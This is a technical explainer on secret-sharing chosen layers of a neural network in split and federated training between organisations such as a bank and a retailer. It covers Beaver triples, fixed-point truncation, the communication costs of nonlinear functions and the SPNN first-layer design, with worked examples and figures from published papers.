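# Secret-Sharing Selected Neural-Network Layers in Split and Federated Training: Privacy, Communication and Accuracy

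## Split training, federated training and secret sharing

Secret-sharing selected layers is a way to train a neural network across several organisations that do not want to show one another their data. The organisations compute a few layers with a cryptographic protocol, on numbers that no single party can read, and compute the remaining layers in the ordinary way. The method is a compromise between split or federated training and secure multi-party computation (MPC), a family of protocols by which parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Split and federated training are fast, but the parties pass each other readable intermediate results. MPC hides those results but is much slower.

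A bank and an online retailer may serve many of the same customers. The bank knows their account balances, their payment histories and which accounts were fraudulent. The retailer knows what they buy and how often they return it. A fraud model trained on both sets of features should outperform one that the bank trains alone, but privacy law prevents either company from handing over its records. *Towards Scalable and Privacy-Preserving Deep Neural Network via Algorithmic-Cryptographic Co-design* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) starts from nearly this case, with two financial companies. Before training, the companies have to match their customer lists, which they can do with private set intersection, a protocol that finds the entries two lists have in common without exposing the others.

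The model is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of adjustable numbers, called weights, and usually passes the result through a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer's outputs, called activations, are the input to the next layer. During training, a loss function measures how far the final prediction is from the known answer, called the label. The training algorithm works backwards from the loss to the first layer, computing how much the loss would change if each weight or activation changed slightly. These rates of change are called gradients. It then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and moves on to the next batch of examples.

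### Dividing the training between parties

Split learning divides a network's layers into two parts and runs them on different machines. Alaa, González Ferreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Split Learning via zk-SNARKs*, write the network as f(x; w) = f_s(f_c(x; w_c); w_s), where f_c runs on the client, which has the data x, and f_s runs on a server. The last layer on the client's side is the cut layer. For each example, the client computes z = f_c(x; w_c) and sends it to the server. The server finishes the forward pass, computes the loss, updates its own weights w_s and returns the gradient of the loss with respect to z. The client applies the chain rule to that gradient to update w_c. The raw data never leave the client, but in ordinary split learning the labels do, because the server needs them to compute the loss.

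In U-shaped split learning, the client keeps the labels and runs the first and last parts of the network, while the server runs only the middle. Activations travel to the server and back, the client computes the loss, and gradients then make the same round trip. In *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) state that this produces exactly double the traffic of ordinary split learning. They consider the extra traffic essential for language models because such a model learns to predict the next word, so its labels are the input text shifted by one place, and sending them to the server would reveal the text.

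Federated learning can be horizontal or vertical, depending on how the data are divided among the parties. In the horizontal form, the parties hold the same features about different people, such as hospitals with similar records on different patients. Each party trains a full copy of the network on its own data and sends gradients or updated weights to a server, which combines them. In split learning, a client with a weak machine runs only a few layers, so it needs less computing power than in federated learning (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025, *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning*).

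The bank and the retailer are in the vertical situation because they hold different features of the same people. *VMask* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual procedure. Each party k applies its own bottom model to its features X_k to obtain z_k = f(X_k; θ_k), where θ_k is the model's weights. The active party, which holds the labels (here the bank), adds or joins these outputs and feeds the result to a top model that makes the prediction. It then sends each passive party (here the retailer) the gradient of the loss with respect to that party's z_k, which the passive party uses to update its bottom model. This is close to split learning with several clients, and *Survey of Privacy Threats and Countermeasures in Federated Learning* (2024) accordingly describes the client with the labels as acting as the server.

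| Arrangement | What the server or active party receives | What the clients or passive parties receive |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split learning | Cut-layer activations and labels | Gradients at the cut layer |
| U-shaped split learning | Cut-layer activations, and gradients for the outputs of the middle layers | Activations from the middle layers, and gradients at the cut layer |
| Horizontal federated learning | Each client's gradients or updated weights | The combined weights |
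| Vertical federated learning | The output of each passive party's bottom model | Gradients for their own outputs |

Apart from the labels, none of these messages is raw data, but the parties compute all of them from raw data. An attacker can try to reconstruct the inputs, here a customer's purchases, from activations. Activations can also reveal a sensitive property of the data even when full reconstruction fails. A passive party can infer the labels, here who committed fraud, from gradients or from a bottom model that has become good at the task. The weights of another party's model can also leak through its outputs. In *VeilTune*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave a data owner the activations for a single batch of 32 sentences, computed with another company's secretly trained weights. The data owner could use these activations to fit a copy that agreed with the original model on 99.2%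 of test inputs.

### Additive secret sharing

Secret sharing makes the messages unreadable by splitting each value into pieces called shares. Enough shares together recover the value, while too few reveal nothing about it. In additive secret sharing, the shares are random-looking numbers that add up to the secret modulo a fixed number.

Suppose the modulus is 100 and the bank wants to secret-share the number 37. It draws 82 at random, sends 82 to the retailer and keeps 37 − 82 = −45, which is 55 modulo 100. The two shares add up to 137, which is 37 modulo 100. The retailer learns nothing about the secret from 82 alone, because each possible secret from 0 to 99 corresponds to exactly one share the bank might hold, and all are equally likely. Now the retailer shares 25, sending 14 to the bank and keeping 11. To add the two secrets, the bank computes 55 + 14 = 69 and the retailer computes 82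 + 11 = 93, without exchanging messages. These results add up to 162, which is 62 modulo 100 and equals 37 + 25. The two sides can also double a shared number by each doubling their own share, but multiplying two shared numbers requires random material prepared in advance and an exchange of messages.

The parties open a value by combining their shares so that one of them can read it. Real systems use a far larger modulus and store fractions as scaled whole numbers. Xie and colleagues, for instance, compute modulo 2^64 and keep 16 binary digits after the point.

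The protection in most of this work assumes that the parties are semi-honest, meaning that they follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they see. Zhou and colleagues accept this assumption because protocols that withstand active cheating are usually too slow to use. It is a strong assumption in split training because, as Alaa and colleagues stress, neither side can check the other's work, so a client could invent activations and a server could return false gradients. Even a semi-honest party can choose its own inputs, so a data owner can add extra sentences to its batches as probes without breaking the protocol.

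The parties must also not collude. In the example, the secret is exposed if the holders of the two shares combine them or if one intruder gets into both machines. Schemes differ in which parties must stay independent. Zhou and colleagues assume no collusion between the data holders and their server, Tan and colleagues assume none among the passive parties, and Xie and colleagues need an independent dealer to hand out the random material. Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026), in *Beyond Latency*, note that independence is hard to guarantee when all the servers are in one place or belong to one provider. They therefore treat a long-distance network with a 70-millisecond round trip as the normal case and a local one, at 0.02 milliseconds, as optimistic. Besides requiring trust, the assumption tends to slow the computation, because servers under separate control will often be far apart.

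### The price of sharing every layer

The obvious way to use these tools is for the bank and the retailer to split all features, labels and weights into shares, run every layer's forward and backward passes under MPC, and reveal only the finished model. No party sees any activations or gradients during training.

The plan works, but it is slow. *CryptGPU* (2021) describes a system that trains image classifiers this way on three servers with graphics processors. One training step of the network AlexNet on 128 small images took 11.3 seconds and about 7 gigabytes of communication, compared with 0.0099 seconds in plaintext (on unhidden numbers). A hundred passes through 100,000 such images would take about ten days, compared with about 13 minutes in plaintext. These tests were run under favorable conditions, with the servers in the same cloud region and a delay of only 0.2 milliseconds between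 them.

Training language models this way also takes a lot of time and communication. For fine-tuning all the weights of RoBERTa-large, a small model by today's standards, Xie and colleagues quote 65.9 hours and 67.4 terabytes, figures that an earlier team measured on other hardware. Their own protocol trains only a small set of added weights, but still needs 2.5 hours and 3.9 terabytes per party to learn a sentiment task from 32 example sentences. Long-distance links make training slower still. *SecP-Tuning* (2025) reports 7,286.6 seconds, about two hours, for one gradient update in prompt tuning over a 100-megabit link with an 80-millisecond delay. Prompt tuning adjusts a short learned prefix and leaves the model's own weights unchanged.

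MPC is slow partly because of the computation itself. *Federated Inference* (2026) ran its experiments on one machine, with no network, and making predictions under MPC was still roughly 50 to 200 times slower than normal. Communication usually adds more overhead than computation, and nonlinear functions cause much of it. To apply ReLU, the parties need the sign of a number that none of them may see. They commonly convert the number's shares into shares of its individual bits and evaluate a logical circuit, exchanging messages at each stage. In a training step that Xie and colleagues built from general-purpose MPC operations, matrix products made up only 9% of the traffic and nonlinear functions nearly all the rest. The figure for matrix products is low partly because most of the weights in their setting are public, and multiplying a shared number by a public one needs no messages. When the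 weights are secret too, linear layers can account for much more of the overhead. In the AlexNet run above, they took 5.6 of the 11.3 seconds.

### Sharing only some layers

If a few layers handle the most sensitive numbers and nonlinear functions cause much of the overhead, it makes sense to secret-share only those few layers, preferably their linear parts, and leave the rest in plaintext. Schemes differ in where they put the shared layers.

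One option is to secret-share the first layer. In the design of Zhou and colleagues, the bank and the retailer use shares to compute h₁ = X_A·θ_A + X_B·θ_B, the product of both companies' features with the first layer's weights, which requires only multiplication and addition. A server then reconstructs h₁ from the shares, runs the other hidden layers in plaintext and passes the result to the bank, which holds the labels and finishes the prediction. The server sees only the sum of the two companies' contributions, not either one separately.

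Secret sharing can also be applied to the layers on the server's side of the cut. A data holder runs the first layers itself and sends shares of the activations to two or more outside servers under separate control, which compute the later layers together. No single server can read the activations from its shares. This design relies more on the no-collusion assumption than the first-layer design does, because the outside operators have no data of their own to protect, while the companies holding shares in the first-layer design do. The later layers also contain nonlinear functions, which the servers must either compute on shares with the full overhead or reveal some intermediate values to avoid it.

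The shared layers can also lie inside another party's model. Tan and colleagues worry that, after months of joint training, the retailer owns a bottom model that predicts the bank's labels rather well. They therefore secret-share chosen layers of that model between the two companies, so that the retailer never holds a complete working copy. For DistilBERT, a language model with 67 million parameters, training took 1.8 times as long as ordinary vertical federated learning. This is far less than the thousandfold slowdown of full MPC, but the scheme also protects less, because it defends the labels against one kind of attack and the active party still receives the bottom model's output in plaintext.

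Wherever a secret-shared layer meets a plaintext one, the parties open a value. The cryptographic proof covers the computation up to that point, but not what the opened value reveals. Xie and colleagues say that their attack does not invalidate the security proofs of the protocols from which they copied weights, because the opened values are permitted in those proofs. Assessing the privacy of a partly shared network therefore depends heavily on experiment.

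### Measuring privacy, cost and accuracy

Researchers test privacy by attacking the scheme and comparing the attacker's success with a baseline, which is what the same attacker could do without the leak. This baseline can be well above blind guessing. In one experiment by Tan and colleagues, a passive party tried to infer labels in a ten-class image task, using 20 labelled examples of each class. Blind guessing would be right 10% of the time. With every layer of its bottom model replaced by random numbers, the attacker still reached 20.3%, because it had its own features and its 200 labels. That is the lowest accuracy a defence can hope for. Replacing only the first layer left the attacker at 39.0%.

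The natural baseline for stolen weights is a model that the attacker trains alone on its own data. On three of the four tasks in the experiments of Xie and colleagues, the stolen copy matched the original on at least 93.9% of test inputs, but the attacker's own model reached as much as 92.2%, so the high match alone is weak evidence of a leak. The leak is clear on the fourth task, which is harder and involves judging whether one sentence follows from another. There the copies scored between 82.9% and 93.0%, and the attacker's own model scored no more than 72.4%. A failed attack proves less than a successful one, because a better attack might still work.

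Communication is measured in bytes, the amount of data the parties send, and in rounds, the number of times they must wait for each other's messages before continuing. Running time depends on both, as well as on the computation and the network, so it means little without the network conditions. The forward and backward pass in Xie and colleagues' protocol takes 1,208 rounds on the sentiment task. If each round waits for one round trip, the parties wait about one second in total on their local network and 48 seconds on their long-distance one. A whole training step, including the weight update, moves 25.9 gigabytes on either network, but it took 59.6 seconds on the local network and 664 seconds on the long-distance one.

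The figure also depends on whether it includes the offline phase, in which the parties receive random material before training begins. This phase adds 6.8 gigabytes for the same step. Huang and colleagues complain that evaluations often leave it out. The omission makes function secret sharing in particular look more efficient than it is. This technique splits a function, such as a comparison, into two keys, one for each party. It reduces the number of communication rounds during the computation, but the parties must first generate and distribute gigabytes of keys.

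The remaining measure is accuracy on the task, compared with the same network trained on the same data in plaintext. Computing on shares loses a little accuracy through rounding and approximate versions of the nonlinear functions, and some schemes also add noise on purpose. The loss can be very small even under full MPC. After one pass through a standard image set, *CryptGPU* reached 59.60%, while plaintext training reached 59.77%. The plaintext reference differs between papers. Tan and colleagues compare their scheme with ordinary vertical federated learning, while Zhou and colleagues compare theirs with a conventional network trained on the plaintext data. Zhou and colleagues argue that splitting itself reduces accuracy, because separate bottom models cannot combine the bank's features with the retailer's in the early layers. If they are right, the second comparison is stricter, since a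 scheme could match its split reference exactly and still be less accurate than a network trained on the pooled records.

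## Computing a layer's forward and backward pass on shares

A fully connected layer takes a batch of inputs X, with one row per customer, and multiplies it by a table of weights W to give Z = XW. Each entry of Z is a sum of products, one for each feature of a customer and its weight. The bank and the retailer can do the summing separately on their own shares, just as they added 37 and 25. The products are harder. If the bank holds the shares x₀ and w₀ and the retailer holds x₁ and w₁, then

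xw = (x₀ + x₁)(w₀ + w₁) = x₀w₀ + x₀w₁ + x₁w₀ + x₁w₁.

The bank can compute x₀w₀ alone, and the retailer can compute x₁w₁ alone. Each of the two middle terms, x₀w₁ and x₁w₀, is the product of a number held by the bank and a number held by the retailer, and neither may show its number to the other.

### Multiplying two shared numbers

The usual remedy is a multiplication triple, also called a Beaver triple after the cryptographer Donald Beaver. It consists of two random numbers u and v and their product uv. The parties hold shares of all three before they start, and neither knows the values themselves. To multiply x by w, they subtract their shares locally to get shares of e = x − u and f = w − v, and then open e and f. Since x = u + e and w = v + f,

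xw = (u + e)(v + f) = ef + fu + ev + uv.

Both parties now know e and f, so each can multiply its own shares of u and v by them and add its share of uv. Only one party, here the bank, adds the term ef, which would otherwise count twice.

With x = 5, w = 7, u = 11 and v = 20, all modulo 256, the shares might look like this:

| Value | Bank's share | Retailer's share | Sum modulo 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
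| x | 200 | 61 | 5 |
| w | 90 | 173 | 7 |
| u | 140 | 127 | 11 |
| v | 75 | 201 | 20 |
| uv | 100 | 120 | 220 |
| e = x − u (opened) | 60 | 190 | 250 |
| f = w − v (opened) | 15 | 228 | 243 |
| xw | 212 | 79 | 35 |

For the last row, the bank computes 250·243 + 243·140 + 250·75 + 100. Modulo 256, the terms are 78, 228, 62 and 100, which add up to 468 and reduce to 212. The retailer computes 243·127 + 250·201 + 120, or 141 + 74 + 120 = 335, which reduces to 79. The two results add up to 291, which reduces to 35.

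Opening e and f reveals nothing about x or w, because the random masks u and v hide them in the same way that a random share hides a secret. However, each mask can protect only one secret. If the parties used u to mask a second secret x′, subtracting one opened value from the other would reveal x − x′. Reusing u for the same x is harmless, because it produces the same e.

*SecureML* (Mohassel and Zhang, 2017), the best-known early system built on this method, trains models on data that its owners secret-shared between two servers. It computes the product as xw = −ef + fx + ew + uv, using shares of x and w where the formula above uses shares of u and v. Subtracting ef corrects for counting it twice, once in fx and once in ew.

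### One triple for a whole layer

The same identity works for matrices, provided that the order of the factors stays fixed. The parties take random matrices U and V, with the shapes of X and W, and shares of their product UV. They open E = X − U and F = W − V, and obtain shares of

XW = EF + UF + EV + UV.

The first layer of a network that Mohassel and Zhang trained on images of handwritten digits has 784 inputs and 128 outputs. With a batch of 128 examples, X and W each have 100,352 entries. Each party sends its shares of E and F, which is 200,704 numbers of 8 bytes, or 1.6 MB, so the two parties together send 3.2 MB. They can send both matrices at once, so the forward pass takes a single round. In ordinary split learning, the client would compute the layer itself and send the 16,384 outputs as 32-bit numbers, or 65.5 KB. Sharing the layer therefore multiplies the traffic by about 49, not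 counting any traffic needed to generate the triple.

Using a separate triple for each of the layer's 12.8 million scalar products would require every party to send 205 MB. The matrix form requires less communication because it masks each entry of X only once, although the entry takes part in 128 products. Secret sharing increases computation only modestly. In linear regression, the simplest case, Mohassel and Zhang count four matrix products per party and training step, compared with two in plaintext.

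### The backward pass

The backward pass starts from dZ, the gradient of the loss with respect to each entry of Z. A weight affects the output for every customer in proportion to that customer's input, so its gradient is a sum over customers of input times output gradient. In matrix form, this is XᵀdZ, where the superscript T swaps rows and columns. If the layer has another trainable layer before it, the parties also need the gradient for the inputs, which is dZWᵀ. Both are matrix products, so the parties can compute them on shares with triples. They then update the weights:

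W ← W − (α/B)·XᵀdZ,

where α is the learning rate and B the batch size. Each party subtracts its share of the scaled gradient from its share of W, with no messages and without anyone seeing the weights. Mohassel and Zhang choose α/B to be a power of two, so that the scaling only requires dropping some extra binary digits.

In a partly shared network, the next layer may run in plaintext, so dZ starts out unshared on one machine. The owner of that machine can secret-share dZ and continue as above, or send dZ openly to both parties, who then multiply it by their own shares of Xᵀ. Sending it openly avoids the overhead of a triple but shows both parties the gradients, which can reveal the labels.

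The three products in a training step involve only three different matrices, X, W and dZ. The parties can therefore mask each of them once and use the opened matrices again. After the forward pass, they already know X − U and W − V. If they draw one further mask V′ for dZ, they only have to open dZ − V′. The prepared products must match these masks, so in addition to UV they need shares of UᵀV′ and V′Vᵀ. Mohassel and Zhang reuse the data mask in this way for linear regression, and the same reasoning covers the input gradient. For the example layer, each party sends:

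| Product | Matrices to mask | Separate triples | Reused masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output XW | X and W | 1.61 MB | 1.61 MB |
| Weight gradient XᵀdZ | X and dZ | 0.93 MB | 0.13 MB |
| Input gradient dZWᵀ | dZ and W | 0.93 MB | none |
| Whole step | | 3.47 MB | 1.74 MB |

The parties can reduce communication further in a first layer, because its inputs are the training data and never change. They can mask the whole data set once, open the masked values before training begins and reuse them in every pass. This removes another 0.80 MB from each step and leaves 0.93 MB, but the parties have to agree in advance which examples go into which batch, since the prepared products depend on it. The weights still need a fresh mask at every step, because they change each time and a repeated mask would reveal by how much.

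With this method, Mohassel and Zhang find that each party's total online traffic for linear regression is only slightly larger than the data set.

### Making the triples

All these figures exclude the offline phase, which generates the triples. A trusted dealer can draw U and V, multiply them and hand out shares. Without a dealer, the parties must compute U₀V₁ and U₁V₀ together, which are the same kind of terms as the two middle ones at the start of this section. Because U and V are random and don't depend on the data, the parties can do this slow cryptography before any data arrive.

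Mohassel and Zhang compare two ways of doing this. In the first, one party (say, the retailer) encrypts its share of V with homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The bank multiplies the encrypted values by its share of U, adds a random mask and sends the result back. The retailer decrypts the result and keeps it as its share, and the bank keeps the negative of the mask. The second uses oblivious transfer, a protocol in which a receiver gets one of two messages without the sender learning which. The parties run it for each bit of one factor.

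For linear regression on 10,000 examples with 1,000 features (76 MB of data), generating the triples with homomorphic encryption took 1,601 seconds and 100 MB of traffic on a local network. Generating them with oblivious transfer took 80 seconds and 19 GB. The online training that used these triples took 0.28 seconds. If the traffic for oblivious transfer grows with the number of scalar products, generating the triple for one forward pass of the example layer would require roughly 6 GB, about two thousand times the online traffic.

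The data owners can also make the triples themselves, since they have to send shares to the servers anyway. This reduced the preparation to 4 seconds and 687 MB. However, a data owner who colludes with a server could reconstruct the weights at some point in training and use them to learn about other people's data. The owners also do not know whose examples will end up in the same batch, so they cannot prepare matrix triples, and the online phase takes about 3.5 times as long.

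### Fractions and truncation

MPC represents fractions as scaled whole numbers, called fixed-point numbers. *PriFFT* (You, Dong and colleagues, 2025) encodes a real number x as ⌊x·2^s⌋ modulo 2^l, where the brackets mean rounding down, s is the number of binary digits kept after the point and l is the length of the stored number in bits. Negative numbers wrap around, so with s = 2 and modulus 256, −1.5 becomes −6, which is stored as 250. Ordinary computers use floating-point numbers, which are far more awkward to compute with on shares. *SoK* (Harth-Kitzerow, Suresh and Carle, 2025), a survey of fixed-point methods for private machine learning, reports that even adding two of them takes 49 rounds in the best current protocol.

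Multiplying two fixed-point numbers doubles the number of fractional digits. With s = 2, the parties store 2.5 as 10 and 1.75 as 7. The product is 70, which stands for 4.375 with four fractional digits. If the parties kept the extra digits, a few more multiplications would overflow the modulus, so they truncate the product, which here means dividing it by 4 to return to two fractional digits. The exact quotient is 17.5, but stored values must be integers, so the result is either 17 (4.25) or 18 (4.5).

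Mohassel and Zhang showed that two parties can truncate without exchanging messages. Suppose the retailer's share is −r for a random r and the bank's is 70 + r. The bank divides its share by 4 and rounds down. The retailer divides r by 4, rounds down and takes the negative. Everything then depends on r:

| r | Bank's share, before → after | Retailer's share, before → after | Result | Stands for |
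|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 150 → 37 | 176 → 236 | 17 | 4.25 |
| 83 | 153 → 38 | 173 → 236 | 18 | 4.5 |
| 200 | 14 → 3 | 56 → 206 | 209 | −11.75 |

The first two rows show ordinary rounding error, which is at most one unit in the last digit. The result is still correct on average, because the exact answer lies halfway between 17 and 18 and the two are equally likely. In the third row, 70 + 200 passes 256 and wraps around before the bank divides, which makes the result badly wrong. This happens for 70 of the 256 possible masks, or 27% of the time.

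The chance of such a failure is the size of the stored product divided by the modulus. Real systems keep it small by using a modulus far larger than the expected values. Suppose an output of the example layer is 10 and the modulus is 2^64. With 16 fractional digits, as in the two-company design of Zhou and colleagues, the product has 32 fractional digits before truncation, and truncation fails about once in 430 million attempts. With 26 fractional digits, it fails about once in 410. If all 16,384 outputs in the batch were that large, about 40 of them would be nonsense.

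This mistake has occurred in practice. *On Probabilistic Truncation in Privacy-preserving Machine Learning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined Piranha, a platform for MPC on graphics processors whose developers recommended 26 fractional digits in 64-bit numbers. Piranha's code used a fixed number in place of the random mask, which hid the failures and would also have been insecure. With properly random masks, the accuracy of the image classifier AlexNet on a ten-class task fell from 69.63% to 12.74%, and that of the larger network VGG16 fell from 88.31% to 10.60%, which is close to guessing. Reducing the precision of both factors before multiplying restored the accuracy to 69.62% and 88.29%. Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues point out that this remedy takes two truncations per multiplication. Keeping fewer fractional digits is simpler, and they cite 12 to 16 as the usual range for 64-bit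 numbers.

Ordinary rounding error hardly matters with enough fractional digits. Mohassel and Zhang trained a linear model to tell zeros from other digits, both on shares and in plaintext, using the same sequence of batches. With 13 fractional digits for the weights, the two accuracy curves almost coincided. With 6, the accuracy on shares fluctuated during training, and with 2 it fluctuated more. They never observed a wrap-around failure, and they estimated the chance of one or more in a whole training run at about 2⁻¹² with typical settings.

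Rare truncation failures become a real concern in larger jobs, such as the training runs with over 7 billion secure multiplications described in *High Performance Logistic Regression for Privacy-Preserving Genome Analysis* (2020). The training method limits them by truncating once per sum of products, whereas the simplest method truncates every product. In the example layer, this reduces the number of truncations per forward pass from 12.8 million to 16,384. A failure just before the activation function also does little harm in the paper's model, because the function brings the wrong value back into a normal range.

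Other protocols do extra work to rule out the large error. *SecONNds* (2025) computes on shares whether a wrap-around has occurred and corrects for it, leaving only the error in the last digit. For b-bit numbers, this takes 2b − 1 secure AND operations in general but only one if the sign is already known, as it is after a ReLU. With three parties, truncation usually needs messages as well. *Quantum-Enhanced Processing with Tensor-Network Frontends for Privacy-Aware Federated Medical Diagnosis* (2026) estimates that multiplying two k-bit numbers takes 3k bits of communication and truncating the product takes another 6k bits.

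Several recent designs try to avoid the overhead of truncation. *NOMAI* (2026), a system for federated learning with private weights, computes modulo a prime of the form 2^b − 1 and truncates once for several multiplications. Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues choose a different method for each layer and merge truncation with neighbouring operations. In their prediction tests, VGG-16 matched its plaintext accuracy on ImageNet using only 32-bit shares and no online messages for truncation.

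Cryptographers have also disputed whether local truncation is secure. Whether the result rounds up or down depends on the same random mask that hides the input. For this reason, Li and others considered such methods insecure under the standard definition, according to a survey by Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues. Santos and others answered that the proofs hold if the definition of truncation allows for this rounding. The dispute is over what a proof must show, and the survey describes no attack that recovers data from the rounding.

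### ReLU, pooling and softmax

ReLU takes a lot of computation and communication because the parties need the sign of a shared number. The sign is the top binary digit of the sum of the two shares, and a carry from any lower digit can change it, so the parties have to work through the addition digit by digit. Mohassel and Zhang do this with a garbled circuit, in which one party encrypts a small logical circuit that adds the shares and outputs the top digit, and the other evaluates it without seeing the values inside. The same digit determines the derivative of ReLU, which is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so the parties can keep the digit in shared form for the backward pass.

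Zhou, Zhang and colleagues report that ReLU is at least ten times slower than a secure multiplication. For 64-bit numbers, they count 8,512 bits of online traffic per ReLU in the two-party protocol ABY2.0. Applying ReLU to all 16,384 outputs of the example layer would take 17.4 MB, more than five times the 3.2 MB for the matrix product that produced them. The matrix product does far more arithmetic but needs less traffic because each opened entry is used for many outputs, while each ReLU input needs its own comparison.

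A protocol can often find the sign from fewer digits. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues compare only 7 digits, which reduces the traffic to 1,415 bits in ABY2.0 and to 704 bits in their own protocol, with no noticeable loss of accuracy for most models. Function secret sharing can also reduce the online communication needed for comparisons.

Max pooling, which keeps only the largest of a group of values, needs a series of comparisons. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) lists what each layer requires in a small network that predicts whether a drug binds to a protein. Each ReLU layer takes 3 communication rounds. One pooling layer finds the largest of 76 values in each of 48 channels. It can do this by repeatedly comparing values in pairs and keeping the larger of each pair, which takes seven stages of 3 rounds each. These 21 rounds are more than half of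 the 37 needed for the whole prediction. The matrix products and convolutions involve 2.6 million multiplications but add no rounds in this design.

Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Neither exponentials nor division can be computed exactly with a fixed number of additions and multiplications, so MPC systems approximate them. One standard method approximates e^x as (1 + x/2^n)^(2^n), which takes n squarings, and another finds 1/a by repeatedly replacing a guess y with y(2 − ay). Each step has to wait for the one before it, so the communication rounds add up. *Private Vertical Federated Inference for Time-Series* (Fenaux, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which activation functions took up to 93% of secure prediction time. In transformers, the type of network behind language models, softmax alone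 took between 50% and 67.8%.

You et al. used function secret sharing to build protocols for exponentials, division, softmax and similar functions. These protocols ran up to 4.02 times faster than versions based on ABY2.0, with up to 7.19 times less traffic.

A partly shared network can avoid most of this overhead by ending the shared part at Z, before the activation function, as Zhou and colleagues do in their first-layer design. Tan and colleagues likewise share only the weights of linear layers.

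### Cheaper functions and their effect on accuracy

When nonlinear functions must be computed on shares, designers can replace them with simpler ones. Polynomials are the obvious candidate because they need only addition and multiplication. Mohassel and Zhang tested polynomials in place of the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. They compared them with a piecewise function that is 0 below −1/2, 1 above 1/2 and x + 1/2 in between. They trained all the models in plaintext to isolate the effect of the substitution.

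| Function | Accuracy on handwritten digits | Accuracy on cancer data |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 98.64% | 86% |
| Piecewise, with the logistic update rule | 98.62% | 86% |
| Piecewise, with its own derivative | 97.96% | 85% |
| Polynomial, lowest degree tried | 42.17% | 72% |
| Polynomial, degree 5 | 84.64% | 82% |
| Polynomial, degree 10 | 98.54% | 86% |

A low-degree polynomial can follow the logistic function closely near zero, but outside that range it diverges, while the logistic function levels off at 0 or 1. A single example with a large input then produces a huge error and a huge update to the weights. A degree-10 polynomial fixes the problem on these data but requires many more multiplications on shares. The piecewise function stays between 0 and 1 and needs only two comparisons, though these still take a long time relative to the rest of the work. Training on a million examples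 took 22.3 seconds online for linear regression and 149.7 seconds for logistic regression, which differs only in this function.

For softmax, Mohassel and Zhang replaced each exponential with a ReLU and divided by the total, which keeps the outputs non-negative and summing to 1. A network for recognising all ten digits reached 93.4% accuracy this way, compared with 94.5% with ordinary softmax. When they also replaced the ReLUs in the hidden layers with squaring, which takes one multiplication, accuracy fell slightly further to 93.1%. Squaring is unbounded, like the polynomials that did badly in place of the logistic function. The network was also small, with two hidden layers, so its result is weak evidence that squaring would work in a deep network.

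### Training a whole network on shares

That digit-recognition network is the historical baseline for training with every layer on shares. It has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 neurons and 10 outputs, and Mohassel and Zhang trained it on 60,000 images for 15 passes, about 7,000 steps. They knew of no earlier system that could train a neural network privately between two servers. On a local network, the times in seconds were:

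| Hidden layers | Who makes the triples | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | The two servers | 290,000 (estimated) | 4,239.7 |
| Squaring | The two servers | 320,000 (estimated) | 653.0 |
| ReLU | The data owners | 14,951.2 | 10,332.3 |
| Squaring | The data owners | 16,783.9 | 4,260.3 |

When the servers make the triples, squaring makes the online phase 6.5 times faster but raises the total time from about 3.4 days to 3.7, because each squaring uses up a triple and making the extra triples takes more time than the online phase saves. When the data owners make the triples, squaring reduces the total from about seven hours to just under six. Over a connection between the east and west coasts of the United States, one training step with ReLU took 30.5 seconds online, plus about 2,200 seconds to make the triples with homomorphic encryption. At that rate, the full run would take about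 half a year, and the authors called such training not yet practical.

Small networks now train much faster. In *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Rare Disease-Associated Cell Subsets via Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2026), hospitals send shares of their data to three dedicated servers and can then go offline. Training a model to detect rare cell types took about 1,200 seconds for 20 passes through the data on a fast local network, and about 2,700 seconds with a fifth of the bandwidth.

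They checked accuracy on a related task, estimating the percentage of leukaemia cells in a sample. On a test set of only 42 inputs, the securely trained model was off by an average of 1.0 percentage points and the plaintext model by 0.8. The cell model is a different network on different data, so its times cannot be compared directly with those of *SecureML*.

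## Secret-sharing the first layer between data holders

A network uses the raw features only once, as the input to its first layer. Two companies that want to hide their features from each other can therefore limit the cryptography to one matrix product and its gradient. Zheng, Chen and colleagues proposed this design at Ant Financial, a Chinese financial technology company, in *Industrial Scale Privacy Preserving Deep Neural Network* (2020). Later that year, Zhou and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, developed it further under the name SPNN.

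### How SPNN trains a network

SPNN has three participants: the bank, the retailer and a server that is supposed to collude with neither. The bank holds the features X_bank, the labels and the first-layer weights W_bank for its own features. The retailer holds X_ret and W_ret. The server holds the weights of the middle layers, and the bank also holds those of the last layer. For each batch, they do the following:

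1. The bank splits X_bank and W_bank into two shares each and sends one share of each to the retailer. The retailer does the same with X_ret and W_ret.
2. Each company joins the shares it now holds, which gives it one share of the combined features X and one share of the combined weights W.
3. The companies multiply X by W on shares, using multiplication triples for the two products that mix one company's shares with the other's.
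4. Both send their shares of the result, h₁ = X_bank·W_bank + X_ret·W_ret, to the server. The server adds the shares, applies the activation function and runs the middle layers in plaintext.
5. The server sends the last hidden layer, h_L, to the bank, which computes the prediction and compares it with the labels.

In the backward pass, the bank updates the last layer and sends the server the gradient for h_L. The server backpropagates through its own layers and sends both companies the gradient for h₁, written dh₁. The bank updates W_bank with X_bankᵀ·dh₁, and the retailer updates W_ret with X_retᵀ·dh₁. Neither update needs cryptography, because each company knows both factors in its product.

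| Participant | Sees in the forward pass | Sees in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Its own features and weights, h_L and the predictions | The loss and the gradients for h_L and h₁ |
| Retailer | Its own features and weights | The gradient for h₁ |
| Server | h₁ and all later hidden layers | The gradients for h₁, h_L and the layers between |

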